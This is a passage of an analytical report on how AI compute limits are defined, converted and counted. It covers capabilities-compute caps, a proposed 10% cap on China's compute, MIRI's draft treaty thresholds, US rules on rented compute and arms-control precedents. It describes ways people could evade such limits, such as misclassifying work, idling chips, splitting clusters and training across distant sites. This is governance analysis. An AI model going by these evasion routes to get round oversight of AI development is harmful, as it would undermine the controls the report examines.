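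Every two weeks, the company would publish its overall allocation, the method behind it, the ratios it used to convert chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that its auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where misreporting carries a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. Publishing the conversion ratios is particularly useful because readers can see how an unusual ratio affects the result.

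### A 15% cap

The disclosures alone would not limit anything. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities compute at 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which capability rises rapidly as AI systems build better successors. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

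A rough calculation makes a delay of about that length plausible. Going from 66% to 15% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. By Epoch AI's main estimates, OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. A company whose fleet grew this fast while it adopted the cap would end the year with about as much capabilities compute as it started with. After that, its capabilities compute would again grow as fast as its fleet. A fixed percentage therefore delays growth once, and the parties would have to keep lowering it to hold capabilities compute constant. The calculation leaves out changes in how efficiently researchers use their chips, so it doesn't establish whether the delay would last a year.

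A cap set as a share of compute also does not limit the size of a training run. If a 15% cap on capabilities work is averaged over a year, a company can put its whole fleet on that work for 55 days. If the cap is averaged over two weeks, the company can do so for about two days. With OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and 40% utilisation, even those two days would be enough for 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits. Parties that worry about very large runs would need a separate limit in operations.

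The percentages in the example are shares of all compute, including idle chips, so a company could raise its allowance by installing chips and leaving them switched off. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for capabilities work under the cap. If it added 200,000 idle ones, it could use 180,000. Excluding idle chips from the total would prevent this, but the allowance would then fall whenever chips broke down, and a company could still hide training by reporting busy chips as idle.

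The cap has a major advantage over a limit on training runs alone because it covers all capabilities research, including experiments. It should therefore slow the search for more efficient algorithms. Lifland warns that if companies delay training but keep experimenting, better algorithms accumulate in what he calls a "software overhang". Progress could then jump when training resumes, and rivals could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Covering experiments also partly answers the objection that efficiency matters more than the amount of compute, though researchers could still make progress by choosing their experiments better.

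Moving chips from capabilities research to other work would cost a company less than switching them off, since they could serve paying customers. But the company would keep all its hardware and could return it to capabilities research within days, and rivals would have to wait for the next disclosure to find out.

### Capabilities research and everything else

Under the proposal, work counts as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Anthropic's measurement counted work as capabilities research only when it benefited capabilities at least as much as safety. A project that was mainly about safety but helped capabilities a little would therefore count as safety research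 in Anthropic's measurement but as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's proposal.

If "any positive effect" on capabilities is read literally, little compute would count as safety compute. Developers who test a model for dangerous abilities also learn whether their latest training method worked. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and such a system could probably improve AI models too. Under this reading, much of the compute that OpenAI pledged to safety could fall under a cap on capabilities compute.

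Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to greatly advance capabilities. This is a sensible test of whether the cap works, but a reviewer still has to classify each job, and small disagreements can be large relative to the cap. For example, a company with a 15% cap might report using 15% of its compute for capabilities and label research that used another 5% as safety. A rival that considers that research capabilities work would count 20%, a third more than the company promised.

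Dean and Larsen worry most about two evasions, misclassification and the use of compute outside the company's own account. For example, another developer's model could write code or run research without appearing in the log. They note that either evasion could happen without any intent to deceive, as staff under pressure look for interpretations that help them. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company has done neither. They also acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and they propose stronger auditing for that.

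Mixed projects need different treatment under a safety quota than under a capabilities cap. If a company promises to spend at least 20% on safety, counting mixed work as capabilities, as Anthropic did, prevents it from filling the quota with ordinary product research. If it promises to keep capabilities below 15%, counting mixed work as capabilities is again the cautious choice, but it may discourage safety research that needs to work with the best models. An agreement could report mixed work as a separate category so that both sides can see how much compute is in dispute.

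### China at 10% of American compute

Shares between countries avoid the need to sort research projects, since all of a country's AI compute counts. In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary proposing that the United States hold China's total AI compute to 10% of the US total (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

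The proposal would let American companies sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than those China can make in commercial quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security would also add up China's own chip production and the chips sold to it, and approve or deny export licences according to how much each sale would add to the total. Moolenaar feared that without this second rule, China could build a large total from many chips that each fell below the threshold.

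A later letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) gives another reason to compare totals. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, but uses more than five times as many chips. Comparing the two machines makes China look further ahead than it is, because it ignores how many such machines each country can build.

How restrictive the 10% cap would be depends on the unit. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. If the cap applied to that year's production and Huawei accounted for all of China's output, China could add 689,000 B300-equivalents, including 529,000 to 627,000 through imports. The imports would equal 1.3 to 1.6 million H200s by 8-bit peak speed, or 2.0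 to 2.4 million by TPP. The institute calculates that unrestricted H200 exports could cut the American compute advantage to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. China would then have 15% to 83% as much compute as the United States, so the cap would restrict China even in the mildest case.

The letter does not specify whether the cap applies to each year's new chips or to the whole stock, though "aggregate compute" suggests the stock. It also gives no unit for the total. Moolenaar lists four measures for judging a single chip, including TPP and memory bandwidth, and offers to work with the bureau on definitions.

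The denominator also depends on whether a country's total includes compute located abroad. In a separate framework, the House Select Committee on the CCP would allow up to 49% of advanced American compute to be overseas. If 49% were overseas, 10% of the compute on American soil would be only 5.1% of all American compute. The same question applies to China's total because Chinese companies use chips abroad remotely. More than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to China is rented abroad. Moolenaar leaves rented chips out of his sum and would control them through a separate rule. If an agreement counted chips by both owner and user, a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rented from an American one would be in both countries' totals.

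A relative cap of 10% also allows China one more unit of compute for every ten the United States adds. Moolenaar wants an "ever-widening gap", but under a fixed 10% cap the gap widens only in absolute terms, while the ratio stays the same. If American compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as worldwide peak speed recently did, China's 10% would equal today's American total in about two years and five months.

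If the United States slowed down instead, perhaps under a pacing agreement between its companies, China's allowance would also stop growing. The allowance would shrink if the United States retired old chips without replacing them, but a licensing office can't remove chips that are already in China or stop China from exceeding the cap with chips it makes itself. On the estimates for 2026, exceeding it that way would require Huawei's output to grow four to eleven times relative to American production. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security could enforce the cap by refusing licences, if it could also prevent smuggling. After that, the cap would need China's consent, and China would have little reason to accept a limit that its rival could tighten by retiring chips.

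## One limit converted into other units

One government may promise to limit its number of chips while its rival worries about the size of a single training run. To work out whether the chip limit restricts training runs enough to address that concern, analysts have to multiply the number of chips by peak speed, time and utilisation, and they usually have to guess at least one of these.

### 100,000 chips for 100 days

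Suppose an agreement lets each party train on 100,000 chips for 100 days, and everyone accepts 40% utilisation as a fair assumption. For H100s working at 16 bits, the steps are:

1. 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 million seconds
2. 8.64 million seconds × 100,000 chips = 8.64 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 240 million chip-hours
3. 8.64 × 10^11 × 0.4 = 3.46 × 10^11 chip-seconds at full speed
4. 3.46 × 10^11 × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second = 3.4 × 10^26 operations

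Only the last step depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That number came from an unofficial slide, but it matches the chip's TPP of 2,368. The B300 reaches 2,500 trillion in a 72-GPU rack and 2,250 trillion in NVIDIA's eight-GPU server. The table also includes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, though its specifications are still preliminary.

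| 100,000 chips, 100 days, 40% utilisation | Combined TPP (billions) | Operations at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.24 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | – |
| H100 | 1.6 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 | – |
| B300 in an eight-GPU server | 5.4 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| B300 in a 72-GPU rack | 6.0 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| Rubin | 14 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

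A party training at 16 bits on H20s would stay under California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A party with rack-mounted B300s could do 17 times as many operations at 16 bits, or about 100 times as many at 4 bits.

The figures in the 8-bit and 4-bit columns are probably too high, because they assume that developers reach the same share of a chip's peak speed at lower precision. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, and DeepSeek trained V3 mostly at 8 bits on chips with the same peak speeds. Both runs averaged about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, calculated by dividing total operations by chip time. DeepSeek's chips had slower links between them and its model had a different design, so 8-bit arithmetic may still have helped. But the comparison suggests that a switch to 8 bits is not enough reason to double a developer's total.

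### Operation limits in chips, electricity and money

A limit set in operations allows a different number of chips depending on the model. A party allowed 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days would need 100,000 H100s, about 40,000 rack-mounted B300s or 670,000 H20s to reach that limit. An inspector who counted 40,000 B300s but assumed they were H100s might wrongly conclude that the party was well within its limit.

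The next table converts four limits from laws and proposals, again at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. The electricity column covers all IT equipment at its rated power, and the rent column uses the August 2025 price of $1.30 an hour.

| Limit in operations | H100-hours | H100s for 100 days | B300s for 100 days | Electricity, with H100s | Rent, with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's draft) | 0.7 million | 290 | 120 | 1 GWh | $0.9 million |
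| 10^25 (EU) | 7 million | 2,900 | 1,200 | 10 GWh | $9 million |
| 10^26 (California, New York) | 70 million | 29,000 | 12,000 | 100 GWh | $91 million |
| 10^27 (Aguirre) | 700 million | 290,000 | 120,000 | 1,000 GWh | $910 million |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. New York's original law had two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, which were nearly equivalent at 2025 rental prices. At $4.50 an hour, the price implied by Google's contract with SpaceX, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $316 million, and the dollar test would have added almost nothing.

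### How long MIRI's small cluster would take

MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and puts controls on any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The second limit should reinforce the first, because a cluster small enough to escape the controls ought to take a very long time to complete a prohibited run.

Sixteen H100s can together perform 1.58 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second. At 50% utilisation they perform 7.9 × 10^15 per second, so they need 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or four years, to reach 10^24 operations. In 8-bit training at the same utilisation they need only two years, because the draft counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. The cluster still counts as 16 H100-equivalents, because TPP discounts 8-bit operations.

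MIRI puts the time at 730 days but doesn't state the precision or utilisation it assumed. Sixteen H100s would take that long at 16 bits with 100% utilisation, or at 8 bits with 50%. The 8-bit assumption is much more plausible, since no large training run comes close to full utilisation.

With rack-mounted B300s, the exempt cluster could have four chips or six, depending on how the parties define an H100-equivalent. If 4-bit training worked at 50% utilisation, four chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 13 months, and six would take about eight and a half. A treaty meant to last for years should allow for the possibility that 4-bit training will work.

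The number 15,840 is also easy to misread because it appears twice in the definitions in *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, with different meanings. One H100 has a TPP of 15,840, and sixteen H100s together perform 15,840 trillion operations per second. The figures match because the cluster has 16 chips and TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, here 16 bits. Someone who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of 16.

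The draft also has two lower limits, which the cluster limit does much less to support. Developers would need approval for any run above 10^22 operations, and could not give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training. At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, the sixteen H100s would reach the first limit in 15 days and the second in just under five months. At 8 bits they would take half as long. A group with a copy of a strong existing model could therefore break the limit on further training within a few months, on a cluster exempt from the controls. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

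Better algorithms would weaken the main limit before the treaty took effect. MIRI chose 10^24 partly to stay below near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. It expects a delay of one or two years before such an agreement takes effect, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. By then, a run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 today, and so might produce a model as capable as R1, or better. The draft would restrict algorithm research once in force, which should slow further gains but would not reverse earlier ones. MIRI says that the thresholds should change with circumstances, and by this calculation the parties would need to revisit them at signing.

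### The American limit on rented compute

The limit of 12 million TPP on compute that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies converts into a speed with one division:

operations per second = TPP × 10^12 ÷ bit length

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the chips would perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, which they would reach after about 55 weeks.

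The formula is exact only if a chip has its highest TPP at the precision in question; otherwise it gives an upper bound. The table below shows yearly totals for the largest number of each chip that stays within the limit. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions sold in eight-GPU servers.

| Chip | Chips allowed | Operations a year at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | – |
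| B200 | 333 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| B300 | 222 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Rubin | 85 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The range is far smaller than in the table for 100,000 chips. At 16 bits, the newest chips do the least work, because their TPP reflects high speeds at lower precision that a 16-bit run can't use. A tenant training at 16 bits would do better to rent H100s.

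A small difference in a GPU's rating can decide whether a supplier needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives ballpark conversions of the limit into hardware. It rates every B300 at 54,000 TPP, so it estimates that three racks of 72 GPUs have 11.7 million TPP, just under the limit. That rating fits the eight-GPU server, but NVIDIA's specification for the rack gives 60,000 TPP per GPU, which puts three racks at 13 million, over the limit. A supplier that relied on the estimate might ship the third rack without a licence it needed.

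According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule should make it harder for companies from arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, so 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. The limit therefore allows enough computing to train a model that impressed the industry at the end of 2024, and better algorithms would now get more from the same chip time. But the limit is much lower than what the United States allows its partners. If G42's quota of 35,000 GB300s refers to GPUs, those chips could perform 1.1 × 10^27 operations a year under the same assumptions, more than a hundred times as many as a data centre's Chinese customers could run without a licence.

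The rule also sets no time period. A company that rented at the limit for five years could carry out 4.7 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, though it would probably not spend all that time on one model. The similarity to the EU trigger comes from assuming one year of rental and 40% utilisation, and there is no sign that American officials intended it.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table ranks the sources of spread for a two-year agreement that caps the number of chips. The spread is the highest result divided by the lowest when only one assumption changes. For algorithmic gain, it is the growth in what a fixed number of operations can achieve.

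| Source | Range | Spread | Can a definition fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain | Three- to sixfold a year, for two years | 9 to 36 | No |
| Chip generation | H20 to B300, both at 16 bits | 17 | Yes, by counting peak speed |
| Boundary of the run | Parameter updates only, or also teachers and failed runs | 8.6 | Yes, if the records exist |
| Duration | 100 days to two years | 7.3 | Yes |
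| Precision | 16 to 4 bits on a B300 | 6 | Partly |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 3 | Only by counting peak operations |

The order of the rows depends on the range used for each. If every party already owns H100s or B300s, chip generation accounts for a factor of only 2.5 and ranks last. Algorithmic gain has no effect on the first day, but at threefold a year it reaches a factor of 243 after five years, more than any other row. The boundary figure comes from the invented example of a model with a teacher, and a model trained only on human text would have a much smaller spread.

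The effects of chip speed, precision, utilisation and duration multiply. 100,000 H20s at 16 bits and 20% utilisation carry out 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, while 100,000 B300s at 4 bits and 60% utilisation carry out 5.7 × 10^28 in two years, about 2,200 times as many. Combining the most extreme value of each factor exaggerates the uncertainty, because utilisation tends to fall when developers move to lower precision.

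The boundary of a training run determines how much of a fleet's work counts towards one model, but doesn't change how much work the fleet can do. It therefore matters when a party converts a chip limit into a limit on training runs, or the reverse. Algorithmic gain matters only when someone converts operations into effective compute or capability, and it multiplies the result of the earlier conversions.

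Drafters can easily remove much of this spread by writing "100,000 H100-equivalents by dense 16-bit speed, for 100 days" instead of "100,000 chips". It then no longer matters whether a party owns H20s or B300s, as long as it trains at 16 bits. Utilisation between 20% and 60% still gives a range of 1.7 × 10^26 to 5.1 × 10^26 operations, a factor of three. Training at lower precision could widen that range, because the definition fixes how the parties rate a chip but not the precision a developer trains at. Counting peak operations at 16 bits would give a single figure, 8.6 × 10^26, but would favour parties that keep their chips busy.

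No wording can do the same for algorithmic gain, because nobody can predict what researchers will discover.

To convert a limit from one unit to another, a reader needs to know:

- the number of chips and the model, or their combined peak speed by dense rating;
- the precision of that rating, and the precision used in training;
- the period, and whether the chips work throughout it;
- the utilisation, and the peak speed used to calculate it;
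- which computation counts towards the total;
- for effective compute, the reference method and its date.

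## Rules for counting, grouping and revising

Many arms-control treaties avoid difficult measurements by giving each weapon an agreed value. The value may be inaccurate, but both sides can calculate it and get the same answer. TPP works the same way, giving every H100 a score of 15,840 whether the chip is training a model or unused.

Conventions are most useful when the true quantity changes from day to day or when measuring it would expose secrets. The drawback is that parties start to design what they own around the rule.

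### Battleships, bombers and plutonium

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons. A ship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the countries had to agree on what its weight would include. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) defines "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

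Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, points out that no ship was ever in that condition, but calls the definition a useful compromise. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, such as the American one, because they would otherwise have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

The definition applied only to new ships. Existing ships kept the ratings their own governments had given them, so the first totals mixed several methods of measurement. Each power could also add as much as 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to every ship it kept. For the 18 battleships on the American list, the allowance totaled 54,000 tons, or 11% of their combined tonnage.

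A precise definition didn't prevent cheating either. The treaty required each power to report the tonnage and dimensions of new ships, but gave the others no right to inspect them. Naval Gazing describes the cheating as extensive and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst case.

The *New START Treaty* of 2010, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Under Article III, each side counted the actual warheads on its missiles but counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been close to zero. The one-per-bomber rule avoided this. It also avoided the storage bunker inspections needed to count every weapon stored for the bombers.

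The bomber rule also made the treaty's effect hard to judge. Fifty B-52s counted as 50 warheads but could carry 1,000. A State Department fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, describes the limit as 30% lower than the one in the 2002 Moscow Treaty. But the Moscow limit was a range, and New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argues that a country already at the bottom of that range would have to remove only 150 warheads, less than 9%. With the bomber rule, it might not have to remove any. These claims could both be correct, because the fact sheet compares the treaties' limits rather than the number of weapons a country would have to remove.

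An earlier treaty, START I, assigned a number of warheads to each missile instead of counting them directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Limits on peak performance are similar, because unused capacity still counts. Limits on operations carried out are closer to New START's rule for missiles, which was more accurate but required inspectors to check individual missiles.

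The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The unit is for planning inspections and does not limit what a country may own. Inspectors use it to compare stocks of different materials on one scale and concentrate on the places where a bomb's worth could go missing.

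The significant quantity doesn't account for differences in designers' skill. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and an experienced designer needs less. The unit is also very small compared with the output of a large plant. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to within 1%, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

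A limit on training operations resembles the significant quantity because both are meant to represent an amount that is enough to make something dangerous. But physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, while nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous AI.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest attempt to write such rules for AI is the MIRI draft, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents with a commentary on each article. The draft aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt it proposes would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

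The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries would join as parties. A Coalition Technical Body would maintain the definitions and coordinate monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. As a last resort, the parties could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a dangerous project.

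The draft divides training runs into bands:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, with code and data; approved techniques only; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The text and commentary differ on the middle band. The article requires written approval from both countries' inspectors, while the commentary describes only a duty to report. The difference matters because the approval rule would let each superpower block the other's medium-sized models.

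Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose 10^24 operations to stay below near-frontier models, and because they did not expect models trained at that scale to be dangerous with the algorithms of August 2025. They chose 10^22 because models trained at that scale had seemed harmless and hobbyists were unlikely to exceed it by accident. They set a separate limit on further training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, many of them openly available. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they might be able to stop large modifications.

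MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake hard. This is a good argument for a low limit, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Scher and colleagues say their numbers are guesses that need further study. MIRI also accepts that a limit set too low would lose a huge amount of value.

A more serious objection is that the limit keeps working only if research is restricted too. Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed threshold, and a single discovery can equal about two years of typical progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips and alternatives to machine learning. These restrictions are far more intrusive than a limit on chips and much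 harder to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to break them. Scher and colleagues recognise this and still consider the restrictions necessary.

The draft also assumes that danger comes mainly from training new models. It warns that an agreement must also control inference once a model can substantially automate AI research, but says that existing models were not obviously that capable in August 2025. By late 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led more than a quarter of its research and development, so negotiators could no longer rely on the draft's assumption.

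### Which chips count together

A limit on cluster size needs a rule for which chips belong to the same cluster, because otherwise an owner could describe a data centre as a thousand small clusters. In the draft, controls apply to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers have a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together.

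| Case | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Two servers with eight H100s each, in one building | One cluster of 16, which does not exceed the limit |
| Three such servers in one building, with no connection between them | One cluster of 24, covered |
| Three such servers in three cities, with no connection between them | Three clusters of eight, not covered |
| 100 distant sites with 16 H100s each, working separately over slow links | 100 clusters of 16, not covered |
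| The same 100 sites, training one model together | One cluster of 1,600, covered |

The draft gives three servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. Including them makes sense even if they aren't connected, since a technician could connect them in an afternoon. But the rule applies regardless of who owns the chips. If three companies each rent space for one server in the same commercial data centre, their chips form a covered cluster, although none of the companies owns more than eight chips. The country must declare the cluster, and would probably pass that duty on to the building's operator.

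The rule also covers hardware that an owner could repurpose for AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so 48 of them in one gaming café would exceed the limit. The draft doesn't define "physically co-located", so two buildings on opposite sides of a street could count as one cluster or two.

Training across distant sites is harder to deal with. Under the assumptions in the commentary (8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation), the 100 sites in the table could together reach 10^24 operations in about a week. If slow connections cut utilisation to 10%, they would need about five weeks. The third test covers these sites in principle, but it depends on what the chips are doing. The owners could go from complying with the rule to breaking it within a day, without moving any chips, and an inspector who counted the hardware would still find 100 permitted sites.

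The bandwidth test is meant to be easier to check, because 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centres. To train a model with 70 billion parameters, the sites would have to exchange about 140 gigabytes of updates at a time. This takes 45 seconds at that speed, so exchanging updates after every training step would be very slow. But if each site trains alone for several hours between exchanges, a connection of one gigabit per second is enough, because each exchange takes 19 minutes. The draft would ban further research into training methods designed to work outside monitored facilities, but developers already know how to train with infrequent exchanges.

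The wording of this test needs work too. It adds up the bandwidth between all the servers, so 26 links of one gigabit per second might exceed the limit even though each link is slow. The definition also begins with "any set of AI chips" above the size limit, which read literally includes 17 H100s in 17 different cities. The commentary refers to interconnected chips, so this is presumably unintended, but the treaty itself should make such a basic requirement clear.

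### Linked sites and parent companies

The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute has a threshold of 12 million TPP and combines a test for sites with a test for companies. An operator must add together the capacity that the customers concerned can use at "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins the three conditions with "or", so two sites that share workloads but keep separate data would count together only under Katten's summary. Counting them separately could double how much their operator may rent out to Chinese customers without affecting its supply of chips.

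The company test applies to customers with headquarters in China or another listed country, and to those whose ultimate parent company is based there. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. National Law Review notes that the rule also covers access through an intermediary. Katten warns that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the data centre is serving restricted ones.

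Even so, the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, not to everything a customer rents. A Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators, equivalent to about 6,900 H100s in total, without any operator crossing the threshold. If the company used all these chips for one training run, a regulator might argue that the sites had become linked, but the operators might not know about the run.

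Summaries also differ on whether to add up unrelated customers. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies" and Katten to compute provided to "a company". If three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 5 million TPP in one data centre, their total exceeds the threshold but no single firm's share does.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A broad reading of the exemption could therefore remove a lot of compute from the count. To apply the exemption properly, officials would need to know what the chips were being used for, as they would with MIRI's third test.

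Operators are likely to adapt to the rule the way navies adapted to standard displacement. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from their other compute.

An agreement that caps how much compute a company controls should add up everything the company and its subsidiaries own or rent, wherever it is. An agreement that caps a single training run should add up the chips that can work together, whoever owns them. Counting only by company would miss several companies pooling their chips, and counting only by cluster would allow a company to own any number of separate clusters.

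### Changing the rules

A counting rule also needs a reference whose meaning doesn't change with technology. The MIRI draft fixes its unit to the H100. If the reference were "the best chip on sale", every new generation would raise the allowance. Moving from the H100 to the B300 would raise it 2.5-fold, measured by 8-bit speed. A fixed reference is clearly better for a cap, though a moving one may suit a trigger meant only for the most advanced developers, since it keeps older and weaker models from crossing the threshold as hardware improves.

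Negotiators often put technical definitions in an annex or protocol, which experts can update without another round of ratification. The *New START Treaty* let a joint commission change its protocol as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Few changes to compute definitions would pass that test. For example, defining an H100-equivalent by TPP instead of 8-bit speed would raise a B300 from 2.5 H100-equivalents to 3.8 and cut the number of B300s a party could own by a third.

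The MIRI draft gives more power to its technical body. If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training runs and clusters. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction. The technical body could also test models from the monitored band to find out what models trained with a given number of operations can do. This is one of the draft's better ideas, because it would provide evidence for lowering the limit without training a larger model.

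Scheduled reviews are slower. The Washington treaty called for a conference on technical developments after eight years, and the MIRI draft calls for one every three years. Better algorithms could make a fixed limit far too loose by the draft's first review.

The parties could instead agree in advance on automatic reductions. Suppose that they cut the limit of 10^24 operations threefold each year, so that it reaches 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. The next table shows how the effective compute of the largest permitted run would change over that time:

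| Actual gain in efficiency per year | With a fixed limit | With the limit cut threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 9.3 times the original | 0.34 times |
| 3-fold | 27 times | Unchanged |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 8 times |

In this example, even a schedule based on a wrong forecast does much better than no schedule. But the schedule can't continue for long. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, cut to a third of its size each year, would fall below a single H100 in the third year, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues use this problem to argue for restricting research. If those restrictions worked, efficiency would stop rising and the automatic cuts would be unnecessary.

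A safety margin gives the parties more time before they have to act. If they set a limit at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous, the margin lasts about two years at a threefold yearly gain. But negotiators can easily give a margin away. In the draft version published by If Anyone Builds It, a footnote says that the 16-chip limit is twice the level that the book of the same name describes as clearly safe. The accompanying commentary says the limit may have to come down to eight.

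Frequent revision keeps a limit closer to its purpose, but it makes planning harder. A company that builds a data centre needs to know whether it can still use it in five years. Each revision also reopens the argument over who gains. A country with better algorithms would prefer a fixed limit on operations, since it can do more with the same number of operations, while its rival would want the limit to account for algorithms.

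Automatic cuts to the limit that the parties can suspend only by mutual consent seem the best compromise. Companies would know the future limits when they invested, and a country that benefited from a loose limit could not preserve it by blocking a vote. A country might still leave if the cuts became too severe. To discourage this, the MIRI draft requires a year's notice and the surrender or destruction of the departing country's large clusters, but a government determined to leave might refuse to give them up.

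## What can be verified in each unit

Parties that agree on a counting rule still need a way to check each other's numbers. An outsider can learn a lot about a country's chips from factory and sales records without entering a data centre, but would have to see a company's unpublished research to check a claim about effective compute.

### Chips, power and peak performance

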